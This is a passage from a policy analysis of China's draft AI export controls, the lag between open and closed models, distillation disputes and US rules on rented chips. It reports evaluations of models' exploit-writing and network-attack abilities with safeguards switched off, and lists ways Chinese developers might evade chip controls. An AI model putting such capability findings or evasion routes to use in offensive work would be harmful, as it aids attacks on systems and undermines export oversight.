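- doing something else for which the ministry has explicitly required registration.

The controls also cover exports already under way on 16 October. The exporter has to work out whether its technology is on the list. It then tells the ministry who it is, who will receive the technology and in which country, what the technology is for, and how much the deal is worth.

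This form suits a contract between two companies. A developer that uploads weights to Hugging Face has no particular recipient or destination and expects no revenue from the upload. But an open licence permits people abroad to use technology from China, so a first release fits the second item on the list reasonably well.

### The three tests for large models

According to Southern Window, the draft restricts the core technology of a large model if the model meets any one of three tests:

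- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The compute threshold is the same as in the American diffusion rule and the state laws on frontier developers, and it may not catch any Chinese open model yet. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good candidate for the most compute-intensive of them. It is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to JRJ's *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro，完整模型权重计划11月4日前开放* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. Suppose Moonshot trained its 104 billion active weights on 50 trillion tokens in the main run, a generous guess. That would take

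6 × 104 × 10⁹ × 50 × 10¹² ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

less than a third of the threshold. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, Moonshot would have had to spend more than twice as much computing power on further training as on the main run. This is possible but seems unlikely for a company that is short of chips.

K3.1 Pro is well above the draft's size threshold, which counts all 2.8 trillion of its weights and not just the active ones. Leading Chinese models often have many more weights than they use at once. Training a model with 2.4 trillion weights, 50 billion of them active, on 30 trillion tokens would take only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the Chinese draft would restrict the model because of its size. A model with 600 billion weights, all active, would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train on the same tokens, so the draft would restrict it because of its compute.

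Officials can also check a model's size from the file, which they can't do with its training compute.

The top-ten test can cover a smaller model that performs very well, whether its developer trained it efficiently or distilled it from another model. Southern Window gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is below the size threshold but was in the top ten in October.

| Model | Developer | Total weights | A test it meets | Weights |
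|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | Size | Public |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | Size | Public since November |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Over 2 trillion | Size | Public in its open version |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu | Over 2 trillion | Size | Secret |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | Top ten | Public |

A ranking is an awkward legal threshold because a model's place depends on what its competitors do. Under this test, the developer of a model ranked ninth in March would need a licence to install it for a customer in Brazil. If three better models came out by June, the model would drop to twelfth and the developer would no longer need one. Rankings also vary with the abilities they measure. Developers must judge for themselves whether the rule applies, but an unreleased model has no public ranking to consult.

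As models grow, 2 trillion weights may become ordinary. The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, but someone has to decide to remove them, whereas the top-ten test adjusts automatically.

The draft could also cover some models for other reasons. It restricts models that a company trains on what Chinese law calls "important data" and then offers as a service, and it prohibits exports of those trained on "core data", a more sensitive category. It also restricts AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities and prohibits the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code. It is unclear whether these entries cover only specialised hacking tools or also general models that are good at hacking, such as Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which RANE says is almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. If they cover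 general models, the draft could apply to an open model that falls well below all three tests.

The draft also has separate entries for AI agents. One covers planning technology that can break a task into at least 20 steps with a given accuracy, and another covers systems in which at least 60 agents work together. Southern Window says these entries could affect the agent products of Moonshot, Z.ai, Tencent and Alibaba if the companies transferred or installed them abroad.

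### What counts as an export

In a Q&A published with the announcement, a ministry spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an API, an app, a website or other online software does not. Running a lightweight version on a user's own device doesn't count either.

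For a developer of a restricted model, the draft and the spokesperson's answers imply the following treatment:

| What the developer does | Treatment once the catalogue takes effect |
|---|---|
| Sells access over the internet to a company in Brazil | No licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Installs the model on the Brazilian company's servers | Licence |
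| Sells the model outright to the Brazilian company | Licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, apparently automatic |
| Helps the Brazilian company run weights that are already public | No licence for the weights |

The Chinese draft would let Baidu sell access to ERNIE 5.0 worldwide and would require a licence only to hand over the model itself. Most closed developers rarely do that, so the draft would hardly slow their ordinary business. By contrast, the June export order against Anthropic stopped foreigners from using two models whose weights never left Anthropic's servers.

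The draft controls would affect a closed developer whose customers insist on running the model themselves, such as a foreign bank that won't send its data to China. The developer might be tempted to publish the weights, since officials promise an automatic licence for publication and the bank could then download them. The American diffusion rule created a similar incentive. In both cases, most closed developers would probably lose too much revenue for publishing to be worthwhile.

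### Does the first publication need a licence?

The announcement excludes AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means. "Public domain" seems to mean only that the technology is publicly available, since an open licence does not remove copyright. The United States excludes published technology from its export rules on similar grounds.

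Southern Window concludes that the open versions of K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would face no real restriction. DeepSeek published the complete weights of V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. K3's licence is more restrictive, but the magazine treats K3 the same way. The announcement doesn't define open source, so officials could later decide that a restrictive licence doesn't qualify.

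The exclusion covers only what the developer has made public. If Moonshot published K3's weights but kept its training methods secret, it would still need a licence to transfer any listed methods abroad. A Chinese firm that retrained K3 for a client in Malaysia and sent over the unpublished weights would probably need a licence too, because the retrained model would still have 2.8 trillion weights.

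The exclusion is harder to apply to weights that are still secret, because it can be read in two ways. A developer could argue that uploading weights puts them in the public domain, so the upload itself is exempt. Older American guidance treated scientific papers this way. Alternatively, the exclusion could cover weights only after publication, in which case the first upload would be an export that needs a licence.

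The Chinese text favours the second reading. The announcement excludes technology that has "already" entered the public domain, and weights have not done so just before they are uploaded. The ministry's Q&A also lists the open-sourcing of AI technology among the exports that would get automatic licensing or other simplified treatment, and it discusses technology that is already public separately, after that. Open-sourcing would not need simplified treatment if new releases were exempt.

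*中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news organisation Caixin, also takes this to mean that models already open fall outside the controls and that future open releases get automatic licences. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) is more cautious, saying that exports of open-source AI technologies "could qualify" for such treatment. The caution is reasonable because the spokesperson was describing a draft and did not specify which releases would get an automatic licence and which would go through some other simplified procedure.

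The first publication of restricted weights would probably need a licence, but the government does not expect to refuse it. The ministry says that under the measures, exporters could generally go ahead as soon as they report. A developer would lose a little time and have to tell the government before the release.

Automatic licensing differs from an exemption in a few ways. A developer that uploaded restricted weights without a licence would presumably break the law, even if it would have received one on request. The government would also know who was about to publish a powerful model and could delay licences without passing a new law. Licences, automatic or otherwise, are presumably available only for restricted technology. If officials decided that a model contained prohibited technology, for instance because its developer had trained it on core data, the developer could not lawfully publish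 it.

If someone published a restricted model without permission, its weights would arguably then be in the public domain, and the government could do little more than punish the developer.

### Why the ministry favours open releases

The ministry gives two reasons for controlling AI technology this way. It wants to keep dangerous capabilities, especially automated hacking, away from people who might attack critical infrastructure or military systems. It also wants to support open source and international cooperation. It promises further help with exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need to send one another for joint projects.

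These aims conflict when an open model is good at hacking. The ministry has no obvious way to resolve this in individual cases, because an automatic licence involves little or no examination of the model. The registration form covers the technology's purpose, but not how well the model performs in dangerous areas or whether anyone has tested it with its safeguards removed.

Chinese experts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, mostly defended the draft on economic grounds. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, argued that regular updates of the catalogue help stop foreigners from cherry-picking advanced technology, and that the United States, the EU and Japan also control technology exports. This is a good reason to control sales of companies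 and secret training methods, but it applies poorly to open weights, which foreigners can download without permission.

A more likely explanation for the lenient treatment is that the government sees more benefit than loss in open releases, as Webster argued about China's policy more generally. The ministry also says it consulted the main companies before drafting the list. Several of the companies in the summer talks publish weights, so they had good reason to ask for lenient treatment.

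### DeepSeek and MiniMax

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reproduces the post, which presents the catalogue as a way to set boundaries rather than simply limit exports.

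The duty in force was to register, and the Chinese post describes a registration. English-language reports made it sound like more than that. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reported that the two companies had won state approval for global use of their models. Neither company immediately answered requests for comment, so the details come mainly from state media and Chinese business newspapers.

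MiniMax's registration covered both open publication and overseas licensing of some recent models and some unreleased ones, according to Cailian Press's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026). This is the best evidence so far that registration applies to open releases and that a developer can register before uploading anything. It isn't conclusive, because a company might register a release to be safe, and MiniMax also had licensing deals to cover.

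The registrations also seem to have been quick, taking less than a week if both companies started after 16 October. But both are well-known developers whose success suited the government's message, and a small laboratory might wait longer. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports the CCTV-linked account's assurance that AI companies could commercialise their products as usual.

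Some people in the industry welcomed the procedure. The founder of an AI start-up with business customers abroad told Cailian Press that small companies used to have to guess where the limits were and were often overcautious. An analyst at a brokerage said that some foreign customers had been holding back because they were unsure about the legal risks of Chinese models. Both were anonymous and spoke within days of the announcement, so their comments are weak evidence of how the rules will work.

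### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two other releases offer evidence on whether the announcement slowed open developers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available for download at about the time the draft came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Z.ai had nothing to register if it finished publishing the weights before 16 October. From that date, it had to register only if the model met one of the draft's tests. It is unclear whether Z.ai registered, and the timing makes this release weak evidence either way.

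Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much better test because Moonshot launched it about a week after the announcement, when the registration duty was already in force, and its 2.8 trillion weights put it clearly above the size threshold. The exclusion for public technology did not yet cover the new model's weights because, unlike K3's, they were not already public.

Moonshot at first sold only access to the model, so the launch was not an export in the ministry's sense. Moonshot said at the launch that it planned to publish the complete weights by 4 November, and it published them that day. TechNode reported the next day that anyone could run the model independently.

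It is unclear whether Moonshot registered. If the rule works as the DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations suggest, Moonshot should have registered before uploading the weights. It probably did, since a company about to publish the weights of its best model would have been foolish to ignore a new rule that two competitors had just publicly followed, but this is a guess.

However Moonshot handled the registration paperwork, it released one of the world's largest open models on the date it had announced, so the registration duty caused no visible delay. This does not show how a licence requirement would work, since registration is only a temporary measure and nobody yet needed a licence under the draft. Officials could also have agreed to the release privately beforehand.

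Open releases showed little sign of falling in the first three weeks after the draft was announced. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot all went ahead with theirs, and on 20 October DeepSeek also published its internal software for running models. A sudden fall would have been strong evidence that the draft was deterring developers. The absence of one is weaker evidence that it was not, because three weeks is a short period and developers had largely finished this work before they heard of the announcement. Whether companies openly release the models they start training in 2027 will be better evidence of the draft's effect.

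### From automatic licences to refusals

Columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models now but is making clear that it can. In July, when nothing had been decided, Gradient Flow had similarly advised that Chinese open models were not about to disappear, but that users should no longer take every future release for granted.

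The draft supports this view. China could already put informal pressure on a developer, as Webster pointed out, but the revised catalogue would give officials a formal procedure, a list of relevant models and a chance to intervene before publication. To slow open releases, officials would only have to stop licensing them automatically. They could do that for all restricted models or, to keep most releases going, only for those that are best at hacking.

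Such a change would not affect K3.1 Pro or other weights already public. Chinese developers could also still sell access to their models abroad. Moonshot, for example, could offer its next model over the internet to customers in Europe or Brazil while keeping the weights in China. The restriction would therefore push Chinese open developers towards a closed business model and slow the spread of their technology more than its development.

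## Would exempt open developers replace slowed closed ones?

If a brake stopped closed laboratories from improving their models but exempted open developers, users might switch to existing open models. Open developers might also catch up with the best closed models, or build better ones.

Users need only an open model that is good enough for the job and hardware to run it to switch from a closed one. To catch up with closed developers, open developers would have to keep improving with no new closed models to learn from. To overtake closed developers, they would also have to find and pay for advances that nobody has yet shown to work. There is direct evidence of switching and indirect evidence about catching up, but very little about overtaking, because open developers have mostly followed closed ones.

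### Switching to an existing model

Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in after closed models' safeguards got in the way, which is a small observed case of substitution. Uren reported that the model helped the company reconstruct the timeline, work out which login credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. No sensitive data had to leave the company.

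CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM 5.2 probably the most capable open model for cyber work at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A substitute therefore only has to be good enough for the task. But Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, and it could run one at short notice. Most of Anthropic's customers did not move to open models during the June export order.

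Open models are also cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated that one run of a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 at list prices with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

Some work is harder to move from closed models to open ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. Closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open models struggled even with those. In the July podcast *Open models recap* (Lambert and Brand), the engineer Florian Brand said that Kimi K3 wrote simpler and more readable code than OpenAI's models but missed unusual cases that they caught. He said he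 could have used it for his daily work, but he would have worked more slowly.

### How far behind open models are

The usual way to measure the gap is to take an open model's score and find when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this on 3 December with an index that combines many tests. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

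The lag grows until open developers release a better model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and Raschka measured it again 29 days later. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. It matched Claude Fable 5, which the June export order had withdrawn.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry presents Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

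In July, AISI had put the cyber gap at four to seven months between release dates, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM 5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it, but AISI considered this weaker evidence because it had fewer of these tests. The AISI and Epoch figures don't show that the gap widened between July and October, because the tests differ and Epoch also counts the time since the open model's release.

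Part of the difference between the overall gap and the cyber gap may be deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. As a result, K3.1 Pro is the best open model overall but not the best at hacking.

The measured gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from spring 2026, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be closer to what users experience.

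Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average overall gap between open models and the frontier of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Together with Raschka's figure, this suggests the gap has been fairly steady over the past year. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used the same kind of measurement to predict that open models would reach the frontier on that date, but Raschka found them three months behind that day.

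### Kimi K3 in July

Kimi K3's position depends on the measure. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that, at its launch on 16 July 2026, the model ranked second on one general index, third on another and first on a test of building web pages. He estimated that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine. Moonshot, K3's developer, said the model still trailed the most powerful closed models. By Raschka's measure, it was 95 days behind when the weights came out.

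K3 did much worse at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with GLM 5.2 and the best closed American models, whose safeguards the testers had switched off:

| Test | GLM 5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for developing exploits | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Exploits that ran the attacker's own code, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
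| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76% figure comes from The Decoder, a technology news site. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders.

Open developers improved quickly after that. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do this, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier and had given it only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's own test supports their finding. In that test, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions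 of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### If closed models stood still

A simple calculation shows what these gaps could mean under a brake. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

Let L be the open lag in months. If open developers stay L months behind, they make as much progress each month as the closed laboratories do. Let s be the share of open progress that depends on new closed models, for instance because open developers train on their answers. If all closed models stand still from one day to the next, open developers lose that share and continue at 1 − s of their former pace. The gap then closes in

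L ÷ (1 − s) months.

With lags of about 3 months overall and 6.5 months in cybersecurity, the results are:

| Open lag | s = 0 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (overall) | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6.5 months (cybersecurity) | 6.5 months | 13 months |

If s were 1, open developers would never catch up, because all their progress would depend on models that no longer appeared.

Whether open developers catch up therefore depends partly on how long closed developers are slowed. In a six-month halt, open developers with a lag of 3 months and s = 0 would catch up after three months and could spend the other three moving ahead. With a lag of 6.5 months and s = 0.5, they would still be 3.5 months behind when the halt ended.

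The calculation also shows that slowing closed laboratories can delay a dangerous capability even if open developers replace them. Suppose closed laboratories would have reached some capability in six months and open developers three months later. If the closed laboratories stop today and s = 0, open developers still reach it in month nine, three months after the closed laboratories would have. If s = 0.5 and open developers keep the same pace after catching up, they reach it in month 18.

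The drawback is that the first model with this capability would be open. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. In this example, the brake would remove that head start.

The formula leaves out several things:

- Existing closed models might stay on sale. Open developers could keep learning from them for a while, so they would not lose the whole share s at once.
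- The measured lag compares released models. Closed laboratories may have better ones in private, as Raschka notes. If a brake stopped only releases, they could keep improving these and move well ahead again when it ended.
- Customers, investors and staff might move to open developers and speed them up. If open developers worked twice as fast as before on everything that didn't depend on closed models, that would cancel out s = 0.5.
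- Progress comes in jumps. One strong release could close the gap early, and one failed training run could keep it open for months.

### How much open developers depend on closed models

Distillation is the most disputed part of this question. In July 2026, the White House's Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, according to Truth on the Market, a law and economics blog. Anthropic has said that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

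Fable was probably not the main source of K3's abilities. It was available for only three days in June and then from 1 July, 15 days before K3's launch. A model with 2.8 trillion weights takes much longer than that to train. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, and it had much more time to collect answers from older Claude models.

Sixteen million exchanges are also few compared with the data for a main training run. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion, about a thousandth of a run on 30 trillion. However, a small number of good worked examples late in training can improve a model far more than their share of the data suggests.

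Dean Ball wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. His view carries some weight because his employer, OpenAI, would benefit if people believed the opposite. Lambert thinks distillation made a relatively small contribution at most. He points to Moonshot's own engineering, including design changes that the company says made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for its previous model, Kimi K2. Lambert favours open models, and neither he nor Ball has seen Moonshot's training data.

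The months after K3 offer a rough test. In the Chinese technology commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) writes that American laboratories strengthened their defences against distillation, and that Chinese developers then released mainly smaller, cheaper models for about two months. Some observers concluded that Chinese developers couldn't advance without distillation. 佘 takes Moonshot's launch of K3.1 Pro in October as a clear counterexample.

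This is weaker evidence than 佘 suggests. K3.1 Pro was K3 with further training, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned from closed models, and nobody outside Moonshot knows how well the new defences worked. The quiet months are also weak evidence for the other side, because developers often go two months without a major release and GLM-5.3 was already available for testing in September.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might also explain why K3 was so much worse at hacking than at other work. Closed models often refuse to write exploits, so a developer that trained on their outputs would get few examples of them. If so, open developers must make most of their cyber progress themselves, and s would be lower for hacking than for ordinary programming. GLM-5.3's rapid improvement fits this explanation but does not prove it.

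Open developers also depend on closed ones in ways other than copying their models' answers. Once a closed laboratory has shown that a method or a very large training run works, others can follow with less risk. Lambert said a Moonshot engineer told him it helps that the company is only trying to catch up, not push the frontier. Brand added that Chinese developers increasingly buy training data and practice tasks from outside suppliers, and may get the same material as American laboratories, but later and at a lower price.

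A halt to closed development would gradually remove these advantages, whereas better defences against distillation would not. Moonshot and Z.ai evidently do a lot themselves, so s is probably not close to 1, but it is also unlikely to be zero.

### Chips

Open developers would need enough computing power to keep up their pace, and Chinese ones have much less than their American competitors. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Lambert recalls that Moonshot's researchers were shocked when he suggested that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand advanced chips to work with.

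So far, Chinese developers have managed with less computing power. They have fewer users, so they can spend a larger share of it on training. Brand and Lambert also think their supply grew substantially in late 2025 and early 2026, through smuggling, rented chips in countries such as Malaysia, and Chinese-made chips. Kratsios said Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. These are accusations and informed guesses, and nobody has published a reliable count of the chips.

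Replacing closed laboratories would strain this supply. After K3's launch, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because demand was so high. If a slowdown at closed laboratories sent it millions more customers, it might have to divert chips from training to serve them. Other companies could serve its open models on their own chips, but K3 is so large that Brand thought just loading it would take a whole server of Nvidia's latest chips.

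Catching up with the leading models takes less computing power than surpassing them. A developer that follows can skip many of the failed experiments that others have already run, and better methods reduce the computing power needed to match an existing model. To build a clearly better model, the developer would probably need larger training runs and would have to go through more failed experiments of its own.

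American open developers may therefore be better placed to go beyond the closed frontier, even though their models are now further behind. Amazon has chips and money that Moonshot lacks. If a brake stopped closed laboratories from training, some of the computing power they rent would become available, and an exempt American developer could lawfully use it. The American government can limit its own developers' computing power much more easily than Moonshot's.

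### Who would pay for the next model

Open developers also need money, and publishing a model makes it harder to earn. Closed laboratories may have less to spend too, if Ball is right that open models discourage frontier investment. Lambert agrees, and explains that free models reduce closed laboratories' profit margins, which leaves them less to spend on the next model. The laboratories also raise less money because investors value them less. He does not expect this to stop OpenAI or Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies, and he thinks society benefits from the extra time.

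Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, an American research centre, replied to Ball in Truth on the Market that free products don't necessarily deter investment. Linux copied much of what Windows does, then became the foundation of Android and much of the cloud business, so companies earned money from the products around it. In his view, free models are little threat if customers keep paying for the best ones. Customers who switch have decided that the best models aren't worth the extra price, which is ordinary competition. Stout says Ball can't claim both that the frontier is valuable and that open models will eliminate the investment needed to reach it.

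Ball could reasonably claim a weaker version of both. Customers may pay a lot for a capability that only one company sells, then stop when a free model offers it. A lab with three months to earn back its costs will invest less than one with nine, just as a drug company would invest less if its patents were shorter. Stout has a better case that lower investment isn't necessarily harmful.

There is little evidence so far that open models have reduced investment. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that American technology shares were already falling when the model came out, and that the Nasdaq lost 1.4% the next day. One day's share prices are weak evidence about long-term spending. Bogaart and colleagues found in November that the amount of new AI computing capacity was still doubling every nine months.

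Ball's argument is awkward for anyone who uses it to show that slowing closed laboratories would fail. If free models make it hard to earn back the cost of frontier development, open developers will struggle to pay for it too. They can catch up cheaply, but they would find it much harder to recover billions of dollars spent on a better model that they give away. On this view, open developers would probably reach the level where closed laboratories had been held back and then slow down.

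Other sources of money could keep open developers going. Amazon and Alibaba can use open models to attract cloud customers, chip makers benefit when more people run models, and a government might fund open models for prestige or security. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert concludes that the long-term gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on technical ability.

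A brake would also change why companies publish their weights. Lambert thinks Chinese developers have published theirs mainly to win users and attention, especially in California. Uren reported that Zixuan Li, Z.ai's product director, said in late 2025 that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models". If closed competitors stopped improving, Z.ai would have less need to give its best model away. A developer subject to the law would have to keep publishing its weights to stay exempt from the brake, but a foreign developer outside the law's reach could keep its weights private and sell access in every country that didn't block it.

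### Would closed laboratories publish their weights?

A closed laboratory might publish its weights to gain the exemption, an incentive that the American diffusion rule also created. Its decision would depend mostly on how much the slowdown hurts it.

A laboratory could avoid a 30-day review by publishing its best model's weights, but it would permanently give up control of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn most of their money by selling access to their models, would almost certainly wait.

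Under a long ban on selling new closed models, a laboratory would lose less revenue by publishing a finished model, because it couldn't sell that model anyway. Publishing would still hurt sales of the older models it was allowed to keep offering and give competitors a better starting point. But the laboratory might at least earn something by running the published model for customers, especially if its exempt competitors were about to catch up anyway.

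The definition of "open" would affect whether a laboratory chose to publish its weights. If the exemption required only downloadable weights, a laboratory could publish under a licence like Kimi K3's and still collect money from its biggest competitors. A test like the EU's would rule out such a licence, which would make publishing less attractive.

Companies that earn most of their money from something other than selling access to models would find it easiest to switch to open release. Alibaba used to keep its largest models closed and sell access through its cloud business, but in July 2026 it announced that it would publish one with 2.4 trillion weights, even though it had no legal exemption to gain. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had been moving in the other direction by making its licences more restrictive, according to Brand.

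Slowing or halting closed training would create another problem, because a laboratory could promise to publish a model, train it under the exemption and then change its mind. If the government enforced the promise, it could end up forcing the laboratory to release a dangerous model. If it let the laboratory withhold the weights, the laboratory would have trained a closed model during a halt on closed training.

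## Could a brake bind open developers equally?

To release an open model, a developer has to get chips, train the model, decide to publish the weights and find a site to host them. Other companies then run the model for their customers. A government could apply a brake at any of these points. A rule that applies before training ends can treat open and closed developers alike, because there are no weights to publish yet. After publication, officials have to deal with copies of the weights.

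### Chips and rented computing

Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Few companies make such chips, and large clusters are hard to hide, so governments have more control during training than at any later point.

Until November 2026, a gap in American export law let Chinese companies rent advanced American chips in someone else's data centre, though they needed a licence to buy them. Liu (2026) explains in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that their foreign subsidiaries couldn't buy the chips freely either. By late 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models on rented chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report cited by the Korean news site iNews24. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing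 power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, controls chips according to who will use them. It does not declare that renting is an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that anyone exporting advanced chips, or transferring them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

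"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster. TPP measures a chip's speed:

TPP ≈ trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

Nvidia's H200 chip performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, and about 760 of these chips reach the limit. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would need almost 13 months to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. If Kimi K3.1 Pro's main run used 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the generous guess given earlier, it would take these chips more than three years. A Chinese developer below the limit could therefore run experiments and train small models, but would struggle to train a leading one.

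The limit seems to apply to all such customers of a data centre together, so two Chinese companies with 400 H200s each would exceed it. Operators also have to count the chips in "linked" data centres together, meaning sites networked to work as a unit. The control still applies after the sale, so an operator that buys chips to serve Malaysian banks and later rents them to Moonshot needs a licence at that point.

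Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has several possible customers:

| Customer and purpose | Licence for supplying the computing? |
|---|---|
| Moonshot rents 2,000 H200s to train a model it will publish | Yes |
| Baidu rents 2,000 H200s to train a model it will keep secret | Yes |
| Moonshot rents 300 H200s, and no other customer is Chinese | No |
| A Chinese online shop rents 2,000 H200s to recommend products | No |
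| A Brazilian start-up rents 2,000 H200s to run Kimi K3.1 Pro | No |

Moonshot's plan to publish makes no difference. The online shop is exempt because it runs a commercial recommender system, which BIS does not consider the same threat to national security. The start-up is headquartered in Brazil, so it can run a Chinese model on any number of chips. The operator may still need a separate licence to bring the chips into Malaysia, one of the five countries that BIS considers risky, unless it belongs to an American company and reports the shipment.

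The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. This is more lenient than its treatment of chip purchases. In January 2026 it kept a presumption of denial for sales of chips such as the H200 to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. How much the new rule slows Chinese developers depends on how many licences BIS refuses. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so any effect on training would hardly have shown by December.

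The rule applies to chip sellers and data-centre operators, not Moonshot. That makes it easier to enforce, because an operator that ignores it may be unable to buy more chips. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion. Malaysia was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips, and China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to iNews24 and EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

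Evasion is possible but gets harder at this scale. A developer could rent through a broker, but the rule also covers indirect access, and operators must investigate who owns their customers. It could rent from several unlinked data centres, which would work for separate experiments but not for one large run, because the chips in a large run must constantly exchange data. It could also say that a cluster is for recommending videos and then train a language model on it. An operator that doesn't monitor what its customers run might not notice.

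Smuggling remains another way to get chips into China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

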